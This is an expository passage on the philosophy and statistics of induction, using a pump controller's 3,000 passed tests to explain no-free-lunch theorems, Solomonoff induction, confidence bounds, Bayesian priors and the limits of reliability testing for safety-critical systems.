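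Goodman's own solution was to prefer well-entrenched words, meaning words that people have often used in successful predictions. Engineers do this in practice. It would be circular as an answer to Hume, since it relies on the record of past inductions.

The customer can't avoid the choice by assuming both resemblances. If runs are exchangeable with regard to passing, a later run is as likely to pass as a test is. If they are also exchangeable with regard to pailing, a later run is as likely to pail as a test is, which means it is as likely to fail as a test is to pass. A later run is then as likely to fail as to pass, so each has probability 1/2. The same reasoning about pairs of runs shows that a pass on one doesn't make a pass on another more probable. By de Finetti's theorem, the customer would have to be certain that the controller passes with a chance of exactly 1/2, like a fair coin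 landing heads, and 3,000 passes wouldn't change that certainty.

Before people can assume that untested cases resemble tested ones, they have to specify in what respect. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) calls this an "upstream choice" that induction doesn't justify.

### Counting all the possibilities

In the 1990s the computer scientists David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved the *no-free-lunch theorems* about learning algorithms, which are rules for getting from data to predictions. Roughly, averaged over all possible sequences of results, every such rule makes errors half the time. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates this with three breakfasts of oatmeal, each of which may or may not be tasty. Three runs of the pump would illustrate it equally well.

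Three pass-or-fail runs have eight possible histories, and there are 128 rules for predicting each result from the earlier ones. One rule predicts a pass on the first run and the previous run's result after that. Another also predicts a pass on the first run, but then predicts the opposite of the previous run's result.

| Results of runs 1 to 3 | Errors of "same as last time" | Errors of "opposite of last time" |
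|---|---|---|
| pass, pass, pass | 0 | 2 |
| pass, pass, fail | 1 | 1 |
| pass, fail, pass | 2 | 0 |
| pass, fail, fail | 1 | 1 |
| fail, pass, pass | 2 | 2 |
| fail, pass, fail | 3 | 1 |
| fail, fail, pass | 2 | 2 |
| fail, fail, fail | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 12 out of 24 | 12 out of 24 |

Each of the 128 rules makes no errors in one history, one error in three, two errors in another three, and three errors in the last. After any beginning, as many histories continue with a pass as with a failure, so any prediction is right in half of them.

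The same counting works for temperatures. Suppose that the controller's result depends only on the temperature in whole degrees. There are 61 temperatures from −20 to 40 °C, and it has passed at the 41 from 0 °C upwards. It could pass or fail at each of the other 20, which gives 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible combinations of results. It passes at −20 °C in exactly half of them. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a general version of this argument.

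Experience with other controllers doesn't change the count. Even if the manufacturer knew how 500 earlier models behaved at all 61 temperatures, the new model could still behave in any way, and it would pass at −20 °C in half the possibilities. This calculation is a version of Hume's objection to arguing from experience. Ebtekar and colleagues conclude that experience can't be the ultimate source of anyone's preference for some possibilities over others.

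But counting possibilities doesn't tell us how probable they are. The theorems give an expected error of 1/2 only if all histories are equally probable, or their probabilities have a similar symmetry. Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that he never justified weighting the histories equally. They cite an earlier analysis by Rao and colleagues, who described the result as a universe in which learning is impossible.

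Wolpert answered that other weightings favour one algorithm as often as another, so equal weights are the average case. But this assumes we should count the weightings equally, which raises the same objection.

Someone who gives every endless sequence of results equal probability is in effect certain that the controller behaves like a fair coin. Schurz has pointed out that such a person is also certain that a limiting frequency of 1/2 exists. The person also treats the runs as exchangeable, and as independent draws with a fixed chance. These three assumptions are therefore not enough for learning, which also requires the person to be unsure what the chance is.

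There is also more than one neutral starting point. Instead of giving all histories equal probabilities, the eighteenth-century mathematician Thomas Bayes made every *number* of successes in a sample equally probable. For three runs, zero, one, two and three passes each get a probability of 1/4. The single history with three passes gets its full 1/4, while the 1/4 for two passes is split equally among three histories, so "pass, pass, fail" gets 1/12. After two passes, the probability of a third is therefore 3/4. Someone who gives all eight histories equal probabilities could also claim to have started without any opinion about the pump, but would put the probability of a third pass at 1/2 whatever the first two results were.

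### Failure without averaging

The philosopher Gordon Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, gets a similar result without assigning probabilities to the sequences. He considers methods that predict each result in an endless sequence, and counts a method as successful if it eventually stops making errors. Every method succeeds on only countably many sequences, meaning that they could be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and fails on uncountably many, which no such numbering could cover. If a method makes its last error on result N, the first N results and the method's own predictions determine the rest of the sequence. There are only countably many finite beginnings, so there are only countably many sequences on which the method succeeds.

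No method is best, because every method has an "evil twin" that always predicts the opposite and so succeeds on none of the same sequences.

Belot also tries a more lenient standard, which allows errors to go on for ever as long as their share shrinks to zero. A method can then succeed on uncountably many sequences, but these sequences still form what topologists call a *meagre* set. The term can be defined by a game in which two players build an endless sequence by taking turns to add a finite string of results. A set of sequences is meagre if the second player can keep the resulting sequence out of it, whatever the first player does.

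By this standard, sequences with a limiting frequency are also rare. The second player can keep the pass rate from ever settling by adding enough passes on one turn to bring it above 0.9, then enough failures on the next to bring it below 0.1, and continuing to alternate. Yet someone who gives all sequences equal probability is certain that the pass rate settles at 1/2. Whether "most" sequences satisfy Reichenbach's assumption therefore depends on how one measures them.

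The customer can't learn from either measure how likely the controller is to fail. "Pass for ever" is one sequence among uncountably many, but someone could give it a probability of 0.9 without contradicting Belot's theorems. The theorems do show that anyone who uses a method, whichever it is, has to bet that the actual sequence lies in a small part of what is logically possible.

### Guarantees relative to a model

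Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that no rule taking only data as input can succeed everywhere. But they point out that many standard methods also take a *model*, a list of hypotheses the user considers possible.

The three runs can show the difference. One rule is to follow whichever hypothesis on a list best fits the results so far, and to predict a pass if there is a tie. One engineer supplies a list of the hypotheses on which all three runs have the same result, and another supplies a list of those on which the results alternate. With either list, only one hypothesis still fits after the first run, so if the truth is on the list, the rule predicts the other two runs correctly. The contrary rule, which follows the hypothesis that fits worst, then gets both of those runs wrong.

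So there is a mathematical reason to prefer the best fit to the worst fit, whichever of these lists the user supplies. The no-free-lunch theorems don't conflict with this, because they apply to the rule only once someone has fixed the list. With either engineer's list, the rule becomes one of the 128 that take only the earlier results as input, and all 128 do equally well on average over the eight histories.

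The guarantee holds only if the list contains the truth, or something close to it. According to *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023), no model has a justification that holds in every situation. Howson made the same point against Steel, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald don't claim to have refuted it. They divide the problem into choosing a method for a given model, which mathematics can settle, and choosing the model, which the engineer has to defend on other grounds.

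### The widest model anyone has proposed

One could try to keep a list from omitting the truth by putting everything on it. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a predictor that comes close to doing this. In its simplest form, it combines every probability distribution over sequences that a computer program could calculate. Each distribution gets a starting weight, and those that gave higher probabilities to the actual results gain weight as the results come in.

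Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) explains that if a computable distribution generates the data, the predictor's probabilities converge to the true ones with probability 1. Another guarantee holds for every individual sequence. A prediction's loss here is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the actual result, so a prediction of 1/2 always has a loss of 1. If a program's starting weight is 1/1,024, the predictor's total loss will never exceed that program's by more than 10, however long the sequence. The shortfall in Schurz's prediction game had no such fixed limit.

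The predictor can predict the block sequence, in which the failure rate has no limit, because a short program generates that sequence. So the predictor doesn't need Reichenbach's assumption. It does need the source of the data to be computable, which Sterkenburg insists is "still a restriction, an inductive assumption". He quotes the statistician Schervish, who joked that, as far as he knew, nature was not subject to the same limits on computation as statisticians.

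A further problem goes back to Putnam's criticism of Carnap. Suppose a computer program could predict every computable sequence in the long run. Then someone could write a second program that runs the first and always outputs whichever result the first assigned no higher probability than the other. The second program's sequence is computable, but the first program never learns to predict it. So no program can do what Solomonoff's predictor does, and people can only approximate it. Sterkenburg concludes that there can be no universal prediction method.

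The starting weights also bring back the problem of "pail". Solomonoff gave more weight to shorter programs, and in an ordinary programming language "always pass" is shorter than "pass until run 3,000, then fail". In a language with a built-in command for pailing, "always pass" might be longer. Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that a suitable choice of language can produce any probability distribution over sequences of a given finite length. After 3,000 passes, users of different languages could therefore give almost any probability to a pass on run 3,001. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) likewise concludes from a related case that the choice of language is part of the assumption.

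Ebtekar and colleagues defend Solomonoff's approach by treating simplicity as relative rather than absolute. They favour programs that are short given all the information a person already has. They prove that a rival can do better only to the extent that its code contains information the person lacks about the data. For example, a program containing next year's sports results would predict them very well, but nobody has the information needed to write it.

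This is an optimality justification like Reichenbach's, but more precise. It gives no reason to think that pumps behave in ways that are easy for us to describe. It also limits only the total loss over a whole sequence, so the predictor could still be badly wrong about the first few cold runs, which are the ones that could flood the cellar.

### Local facts instead of a principle

Some philosophers think the search for a general assumption was misguided. In 1988 Elliott Sober accused Hume of a fallacy. Every induction requires some assumption, but it doesn't follow that all inductions require the same one, just as it doesn't follow from everyone having a mother that everyone has the same mother. If Sober is right, the second and sixth steps of Hume's argument fail, because the customer's inference may rest on a fact about relays and the baker's on a fact about flour.

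Samir Okasha went further and denied that inductions share even a rule. He still recommended that people revise their probabilities by Bayes's method, but he didn't count this as a rule of induction, because the resulting opinion depends on the earlier opinion as well as on the data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that everyone who revises opinions this way follows a common rule.

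The most developed view of this kind is the *material theory of induction*, proposed by the philosopher of science John Norton. In *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, he holds that facts about the subject matter, rather than universal rules, justify inductions. He quotes John Stuart Mill, who wondered why a single instance is sometimes enough for a generalisation when at other times a huge number hardly helps. On Norton's view, the difference depends on the facts about each subject. A chemist who carefully measures the melting point of one sample of pure tin can generalise to all pure tin, because samples of a pure element generally melt at the same temperature. No comparable fact connects a controller's behaviour at 20 °C with its behaviour in frost, unless someone finds one in the design.

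The objection is that this replaces a circle with a regress. Suppose the customer expects run 3,001 to pass because one more run will hardly wear the relay's contacts. The engineer knows this from wear tests on other relays. Those tests are relevant because the factory uses the same alloy for all its contacts, and the engineer believes that because inspectors have checked some batches. Although none of these facts is the uniformity of nature, each goes beyond what anyone has observed and so rests on a further induction.

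Sober himself acknowledged this regress. Okasha suggested that an infinite regress may be less bad than a vicious circle. Norton denies that there is a harmful regress. He argues that the facts in a mature science support one another, rather than each depending on a more general fact, as the objection assumes. Scientists who lack evidence for a fact they need can adopt it provisionally and look for the evidence later. Some of the support will be circular, but Norton thinks that circularity is harmful only if it leads to a contradiction or leaves the result undetermined, and that scientists routinely deal with both problems.

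This is a good description of how the sciences fit together, but it is less convincing as an answer to Hume. He could grant that all our beliefs about relays, alloys and inspections fit together perfectly and still ask why they should stay true tomorrow. Norton's theory also requires the supporting facts to be true, and the customer can judge that only by further inductions. Marc Lange has also objected, citing historical cases in which scientists made inductions with hardly any background theory.

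The local view is still a clear improvement for someone who has to judge a particular inference. An engineer can find out whether the contacts wear, and might discover that they do, but nobody can test whether nature is uniform.

### Checking the assumption behind an argument

When someone argues from tested cases to untested ones, a reader can look in three steps for the uniformity the argument assumes, before asking how many tests there were.

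1. *Name the respect.* Write down what the untested cases are supposed to have in common with the tested ones. "The controller will go on behaving normally" is too vague. "The controller will keep the pressure within the set limits" is something that an observer could find to be false. It also helps to try a rival such as "pail", and to ask what the person arguing knows that counts against it.
2. *Name the range.* State which cases the resemblance covers, including the individual device, the conditions and the period. For the next-run conclusion, the range might be this controller, between 0 and 40 °C, for one more run. For a customer who wants 50,000 runs it has to include a worn relay, and for the cold conclusion it has to include frost.
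3. *Ask for the evidence that the resemblance extends over that range.* By Lipton's criterion, it should be evidence that would probably have looked different if the resemblance broke down somewhere within it. Measurements of wear on similar relays meet this condition for the 50,000 runs.

The controller's 3,000 passes at warm temperatures don't meet the last step's condition for concluding that it works in the cold, since a controller that failed only in frost would have passed those tests too. The customer should ask the manufacturer for other evidence, such as the relay's rated temperature range, and ask who measured it.

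## Working out what a run of passed tests supports

Suppose the customer has done this checking for warm runs and found that the relay's contacts hardly wear and that the cellar doesn't differ from the test bench in any way that matters. The customer is willing to assume that all runs between 0 and 40 °C, tested or later, have the same unknown chance p of failure. The customer can then use the number of tests to calculate a limit on p.

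### A bound from no failures

A run that fails with chance p passes with chance 1 − p, so 3,000 independent runs all pass with chance (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. If p is 0.01, that chance is less than one in a trillion. If p is 0.0001, it is about 0.74, and a clean record is no surprise. Statisticians usually draw the line at 5 per cent and look for the value of p at which a clean record has exactly that chance:

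(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3,000) ≈ 0.000998.

After n passes and no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate at confidence level C is 1 − (1 − C)^(1/n). Setting C to 0.95 gives the 95 per cent bound.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05. The right side is almost exactly −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. For 3,000 tests it gives 0.001. Halving the bound takes twice as many tests, and a single failure among the 3,000 would have raised it to about 0.0016.

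Passing 3,000 tests does not by itself justify installing the pump, even though the exact 95 per cent confidence bound on its failure probability is just below 1/1,001. Given what a flood would cost, the customer should not install the pump if its failure probability is above 1/1,001. Applying that rule requires a probability, and the 95 per cent confidence level is not the probability that the pump's failure probability is below the bound.

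### What the 95 per cent describes

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, explain that the figure means that if the failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5 per cent. This limits how likely a bad controller is to pass every test, but it doesn't establish how likely this controller is to be bad.

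Suppose a factory makes 10,000 controllers. One never fails, and the other 9,999 each fail at random, on average once in 500 runs. A bad controller has a chance of about 0.0025 of passing 3,000 tests in a row, so about 25 of them do, along with the perfect one. A customer who buys one of these 26 can say with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below 0.001, but the probability that this is true is about 4 per cent, because only one of the 26 has a failure rate that low.

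The method is still as reliable overall as claimed. If the engineer tests all 10,000 controllers and calculates a bound for each, fewer than 2 per cent of the bounds are too low. But the errors are concentrated among the controllers with the best records, which are the ones people buy. Kalra and Paddock make the general point in a footnote to *Driving to Safety*, their 2016 report on self-driving cars for the RAND Corporation. Before the tests, the bound is a random quantity and has a probability of being right. After the tests, the true rate either lies below the bound or doesn't, so they speak of confidence instead of probability.

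### Laplace's rule and the next 30,000 runs

To calculate the probability that the failure rate is low, the customer needs a prior, which is an opinion about the rate held before the tests. Bayes and Pierre-Simon Laplace used a neutral prior that amounts to treating every rate from 0 to 1 as equally probable. With this prior, if an outcome has occurred in m of n cases, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the probability that it occurs next time as (m + 1)/(n + 2). This is Laplace's *rule of succession*, which is the same as Carnap's rule with λ = 2 and two types of outcome. After 3,000 passes, the probability of a failure on the next run is 1/3,002, or about 0.0003, whereas the straight rule gives zero.

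The same prior supports much less confidence that a long stretch of further runs will all pass. Averaged over all the failure rates, the probability of n passes in a row is 1/(n + 1). The probability of m further passes after n is therefore (n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

| Further runs after 3,000 passes | Probability that all of them pass |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9997 |
| 3,000 | 0.50 |
| 30,000 | 0.09 |
| 50,000 | 0.06 |
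| Endlessly many | 0 |

These figures justify installing the pump for a customer who needs it once, but a customer who will start it 50,000 times and can't tolerate a single flood should expect a failure. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found the same pattern for running time. Someone who starts out knowing nothing about a program, and then sees it run for t hours without failing, should give it an even chance of running another t hours without failing.

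Laplace's prior, which treats all failure rates as equally probable at the start, gives a probability of about 0.95 that the failure rate is below 0.001. If that prior is correct, someone who misreads the confidence level as a probability gets the right number by luck. In the factory, the failure rates were not equally probable at the start, and the correct probability was 0.04.

### Giving "never fails" a chance

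The zero at the bottom of the table comes from the prior. A prior that spreads probability evenly over all the rates between 0 and 1 gives no probability to any single rate, including a rate of exactly zero. Bayes's method only multiplies prior probabilities, so a hypothesis that starts with probability zero keeps probability zero.

Suppose the customer instead gives "never fails" a probability of 0.1 and spreads the other 0.9 evenly. If the hypothesis is true, 3,000 passes are certain. If it is false, their probability is 1/3,001. The probability of "never fails" after the tests is

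0.1/(0.1 + 0.9/3,001) ≈ 0.997.

The probability of 30,000 further passes is now also about 0.997, compared with 0.09 under Laplace's prior. Both calculations use the same test record and the same assumption about the source, so the whole difference comes from the customer's starting probability of 0.1. A starting probability of one in a thousand would have risen to 0.75, and one in a million to only 0.003.

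The even spread is more doubtful than the starting value of 0.1. It puts 99.9 per cent of its probability on failure rates above 0.001, and almost every controller with such a rate would have failed a test, so the passed tests strongly favour "never fails". If the customer had instead put the other 0.9 on a failure rate of one in 10,000, the same record would have raised "never fails" only from 0.1 to 0.13. Engineers who know the trade will usually find that alternative more realistic than an even spread, since few manufacturers send out a controller that fails every third run.

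Zhao and colleagues think people who have to state a complete prior will make assumptions they can't defend. Their method, *conservative Bayesian inference*, needs only a partial opinion, such as "I am 80 per cent confident that the failure rate is below one in a thousand". It then searches all the priors that fit this opinion for the one that makes the desired conclusion least probable. They prove that, for an opinion of this form, the worst case is a prior that puts all its probability on two failure rates.

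The customer needs only the 0.1 for "never fails" to apply the idea. The worst case for that hypothesis puts the other 0.9 on a failure rate so small that 3,000 tests would never reveal it, so the probability of "never fails" stays at 0.1. For the weaker claim that the rate is at most 0.001, the worst case puts the 0.9 just above 0.001, and the probability is 0.69. Raising it to 0.95 would take about 5,100 tests without a failure. The two calculations show that a prior that is cautious about one claim needn't be cautious about another, and Zhao and colleagues warn that careless attempts at caution can lead to overconfidence.

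### An axiom about endless lists

Pomatto and Sandroni (2017), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Inductive Inference*, ask what conditions a person's probabilities must meet for data to bring a universal law close to certainty. The person in their model gives some probability to each law on a list, such as "every run passes" or "every run passes until run 5,000 and fails from then on", and some to there being no law. They prove that accumulating data that fit a law must push its probability towards 1 if and only if the person's probabilities obey *countable additivity*. This axiom says that the probability that one of an endless list of mutually exclusive possibilities is true equals the sum of their separate probabilities.

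"The first failure comes on run 1", "on run 2" and so on form such a list. If their probabilities add up to 0.9, the part of the sum beyond run n must shrink towards zero as n grows. After enough passes, almost all the remaining probability belongs to "never fails".

Someone who rejects the axiom can be 50 per cent sure that the controller will fail one day and still give probability zero to a first failure on any particular run. Passed tests then leave the probability of "never fails" at 1/2, even after three billion of them. Although this opinion sounds perverse, it breaks none of the other rules of probability, and the axiom is controversial.

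Even this doubter expects the next 1,000 runs to pass. Pomatto and Sandroni prove that if a pattern goes on long enough, anyone whose probabilities are coherent will become almost certain that it will continue for any fixed number of further cases. The probability that the pump passes t runs in a row falls as t grows, but it can't fall below the probability that the pump never fails. It therefore levels off, and t + 1,000 passes become almost as probable as t passes.

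A customer with 50,000 runs ahead only needs to know about a bounded future. The theorem, however, describes what people will come to expect, not what the pump will do. It also gives no value for t, so it has the same gap as Reichenbach's guarantee about the limit.

### Drawing lots

Engineers can sometimes make the assumption about the source true by choosing which items to test at random. Suppose a manufacturer has 100,000 finished controllers in a warehouse, picks 3,000 by lottery, and gives each a test that a faulty one always fails. All 3,000 pass. If 100 of the 100,000 were faulty, the chance that the lottery missed every one of them would be about 0.97¹⁰⁰, or just under 5 per cent. The manufacturer can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one in a thousand are faulty. This holds even if quality slipped during the year or all the faulty controllers sit on one shelf,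 because the calculation relies only on the lottery for its randomness.

Engineers can choose test conditions at random, in the proportions in which they will occur in use, although they cannot sample future runs themselves. Littlewood and Strigini require this of software tests, and they point out that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. For the pump, this would mean drawing temperatures and water levels at random from the cellar's records instead of running most tests at 20 °C. This approach still assumes that conditions in the cellar next year will be like last year's.

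The philosopher Donald Williams in 1947, and later David Stove, hoped to do without any such assumption. Their argument begins with the mathematical fact that in any large population of runs, whatever its failure rate, more than 95 per cent of the possible samples of 3,000 have a failure rate within two percentage points of the population's. It then infers that the 3,000 tests, being one such sample, very probably have a failure rate that close to their own population's. Since none of them failed, the population's failure rate is very probably below 2 per cent. If this argument worked, it would answer Hume, because the mathematical fact doesn't depend on experience.

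Several critics replied that the argument needs a random sample. Patrick Maher and others answered that people don't have to know that a sample is random, as long as they have no reason to think it favours some cases.

Hacking found a worse fault in the last step, and Maher, who had defended the argument on the first point, agreed with him on this one. "Samples match their populations" is highly probable in the sense that someone who always says it will usually be right. That doesn't make it highly credible for every sample. In the factory with one perfect controller, the statement "the observed failure rate is within 0.0019 of the true one" is right for about 98 per cent of the controllers, but for only one of the 26 that never failed a test. To know how credible the statement is for a controller with a clean record, the customer needs a prior, in this case the shares of good and bad controllers.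 A lottery secures the 5 per cent but doesn't supply that prior.

### Tests that repeat one another

The exponent in (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ is also correct only if the runs were independent. Suppose that the engineer chose 30 combinations of temperature, voltage and water level, and ran each of them 100 times with trivial changes. If the controller always passes or always fails on a given combination, the last 99 runs of each hundred add no information. The record then contains 30 independent passes, and the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or about 0.095, which is 95 times the earlier bound.

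Runs can also depend on one another because a fault persists. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, work with two unknown quantities, the chance that a run fails and the chance that it fails if the previous run did. Suppose the pump tends to stay jammed, so that nine failures in ten are followed by another. Failures then come in bunches of ten on average, with long gaps between them, and a tester can easily land in one of those gaps. In this model, 3,000 passes in a row give a 95 per cent bound of about 0.01, ten times the usual one.

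The total number of passed tests doesn't show how many different situations the engineer tried or whether anyone reset the controller between runs, so a customer who receives a test report should ask about both.

### A billion hours

A failure rate of one in a thousand is far too high for machines that lives depend on. Civil aviation usually requires critical systems to have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Littlewood and Strigini show that this requirement is less strict than it sounds. For 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, that rate gives a probability of about 0.1 that at least one such failure occurs, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

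By the rule of three, showing such a rate with 95 per cent confidence takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. In 1993 Butler and Finelli made a similar calculation at NASA, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, for a system allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour missions. One copy would run for more than a million years, on average, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running side by side, the first failure would still take 114 years on average.

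People have tried to get around these numbers, mostly without success. One approach is to repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one set of data that Littlewood and Strigini discuss, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testers find the frequent faults first, so later repairs improve reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

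Another way is to install two controllers from different makers. If each fails once in a thousand runs and they fail independently, they fail together once in a million. But experiments with separately written programs found much less benefit than that, partly because some situations are hard for every designer. A sudden drop in voltage might well stop both controllers.

A good record of the development method helps a little. If a method has produced a sufficiently reliable system ten times out of ten, Laplace's rule still gives a 1 in 12 chance that it will fail to do so next time. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that test results can hardly create confidence at this level. Someone who wants an even chance that a system will run for a million hours without failure, but will test it for only a thousand, must more or less believe that it will run that long before the tests begin.

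The most promising way to shorten testing is to run the tests faster than the system acts in normal use. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system which acts only once a day could meet their target after 1.3 years of testing, if each test took a tenth of a second. They add that flight controls act at least ten times a second, which rules this out for aircraft. A pump controller might act rarely enough, but only its software would run that fast, so the test would leave out the relay.

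Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found their basic message still valid after twenty years. Cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but the main doubt was now whether the simulation, and the program that judges its results, could be trusted. They also denied ever having set a fixed limit on what tests can show. The limit depends on the system and on what people already know about similar ones. Reliability requirements had meanwhile become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British reactor was required to fail at most once in a billion demands, a hundredth of the rate allowed for its predecessor twenty years earlier.

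### Miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock applied the bound for a record with no failures to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20 per cent, instead of only bounding it, would take 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths over that distance.

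When they wrote, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles. By 2020, according to Zhao and colleagues, Waymo, the successor to Google's project, had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads, only about 7 per cent of 275 million. A company could still reach that total, since 2,000 cars at the same pace would cover the distance in under eight months. Injuries are much easier to study because they are more common. Less than four million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars match the human rate.

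It is harder to show that all those miles can be counted together than to add them up. The formula assumes that the car and its driving conditions stay the same, but companies keep updating the software and moving into new cities. Waymo had also driven more than 10 billion miles in simulation by 2020, but these support a claim about real roads only to the extent that the simulator resembles them.

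What a run of passed tests supports also depends on how companies record failures. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a monitor that either allows a car's next manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can fail by braking unnecessarily or by missing a real danger. They find that if the log lists both simply as failures, even an assessor who tries to use it cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. In their worked example, they count only decisions from one narrow set of circumstances, such as city driving by day on dry roads within a certain range of speeds. This makes it more plausible that the cases come from the same source, but it leaves fewer cases to count and excludes snowy roads.

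## Extending the inference to kinds of case never tested

Each warm test the controller passes lowers the upper bound on its failure rate in warm conditions. But a run at −20 °C is a *new kind of case*, one the testing process could not have produced, because the engineer never set the temperature below 0 °C. Warm tests can raise the probability that the controller works in frost only up to a limit, which the customer may reach within a few hundred tests.

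### Why further warm tests stop helping

Suppose that before the tests the customer considers three hypotheses: the controller never fails at any temperature (probability 0.5), it fails one run in a hundred at every temperature (0.3), or it never fails in warm conditions but always fails in frost (0.2).

If the controller works everywhere or fails only in frost, it is certain to pass n warm tests in a row. If it fails one run in a hundred, the probability of n passes is 0.99ⁿ. Bayes's method multiplies the starting probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the passes under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

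| Warm passes | Sound everywhere | Faulty everywhere | Faulty only in frost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 300 | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| 3,000 | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| 3 billion | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.29 |

The first few hundred warm tests raise the probability of a sound controller from 0.5 to 0.71. They do this by almost eliminating the fault that shows at every temperature, which would have caused some failures in frost too. Further warm tests add almost nothing, because they don't change the ratio between the other two hypotheses, which stays at 2.5 to 1 (0.5 to 0.2 at the start) in every row.

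This holds for any two hypotheses H₁ and H₂ and any evidence E, because Bayes's theorem implies that

P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = P(H₁) / P(H₂) × P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂).

If both hypotheses give the evidence the same probability, the last fraction is 1 and the ratio does not change. This holds even if the runs are not independent or exchangeable. The result expresses Lipton's point about weak inductions numerically.

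The customer's ratio of 2.5 to 1 is far below the 1,000 to 1 that the cost of a flood requires, so the customer should not install the pump. Another customer might have started with a ratio of 5,000 to 1 and would install it. The two could watch three billion warm passes together and still disagree by the same factor of 2,000, although evidence often brings people with different starting opinions closer to agreement.

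Cold tests would change the ratio quickly. Even if the frost fault appeared in only half of all cold runs, each cold pass would double the ratio in favour of a sound controller, and nine passes would raise it from 2.5 to 1,280.

Recording measurements from the warm tests, and not only "pass" or "fail", could also change the probability of a fault in frost. If the relay takes 5 milliseconds to close at 40 °C, 6 at 20 °C and 12 at 0 °C, a fault in frost becomes more probable, although every run was a pass. If it takes 5 milliseconds throughout, a fault caused by gradual stiffening becomes less probable. Such measurements can rule out the frost faults that an engineer has some reason to fear, but not every possible one, since someone can always describe a fault that leaves the warm closing times unchanged, much as Goodman could always define another word like "grue".

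### Two series of runs

Reichenbach's argument concerns a series that someone has begun to observe, such as the customer's warm runs. The cold runs are a separate series, and nobody has observed any of them, so the straight rule gives zero failures divided by zero runs, which is undefined.

Even a customer who knew the exact limit of the failure rate over an endless series of warm runs would learn nothing from it about the failure rate in the cold. A warm failure rate of zero is compatible with a cold failure rate of 0, 1 or anything in between.

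Reichenbach's guarantee also applies if we treat all runs of the controller as one long series that began with the 3,000 tests. The straight rule will find the limit of that series, if it has one, but it does so by adding cold runs to the record, which the customer hoped to avoid. Suppose that a tenth of the runs in the cellar take place in frost and the controller fails in every one of them. The limit is then 0.1. After 300 runs in the cellar there will have been 30 floods, and the estimated failure rate will be 30/3,300, or about 0.009.

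### Reichenbach's substance that had not melted

Reichenbach described scientific method as a system of *concatenated inductions*, in which scientists use inductions about whole series to correct an induction within a single one.

In Reichenbach's example, chemists had melted almost every substance by heating it enough, but they had not managed to melt carbon. In a table with a row for each substance and temperature rising from left to right, the rows for copper and iron begin with "solid" and end with "melted", while the row for carbon contains only "solid". Induction along carbon's row leads to the conclusion that carbon never melts, but induction down the table leads to the opposite conclusion, because nearly all the other rows end in melting. Reichenbach let the second induction overrule the first. In his terms, the blind posit that carbon can't melt gets a low weight from the other substances.

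Reichenbach considered the objection that chemists had better reasons than counting rows, since they knew from atomic theory that heat makes atoms move faster and so breaks up a solid. He replied that such theories are themselves products of induction. Galileo had measured falling bodies and Kepler had studied the motion of Mars. Newton found one formula that fitted both, and from then on observations of falling stones supported successful predictions about planets, a very different kind of case, and vice versa.

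The manufacturer could do something similar. Suppose that 50 earlier models passed their warm tests and were then tested in a cold chamber at −20 °C, where 48 worked. The straight rule, applied to models instead of runs, gives a weight of 0.96 to the posit that a model which works in the warm also works in the cold. The customer's ratio is now 24 to 1 instead of 2.5 to 1, but still far from 1,000 to 1. By Laplace's rule, reaching that would take about 1,000 earlier models, all of which worked in the cold.

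This inference depends on the new controller model belonging in the same table as the old ones, and Reichenbach's own example shows how that premise can fail. At ordinary pressure, heated carbon turns straight from a solid into vapour. It becomes a liquid only at roughly a hundred times atmospheric pressure. Chemists were right that liquid carbon was possible, but anyone who expected to produce it by adding heat in an open furnace was wrong. The table didn't include pressure, and carbon is one of the few elements for which that mattered. The new controller might likewise differ in something its table leaves out, such as being the first with a plastic relay housing.

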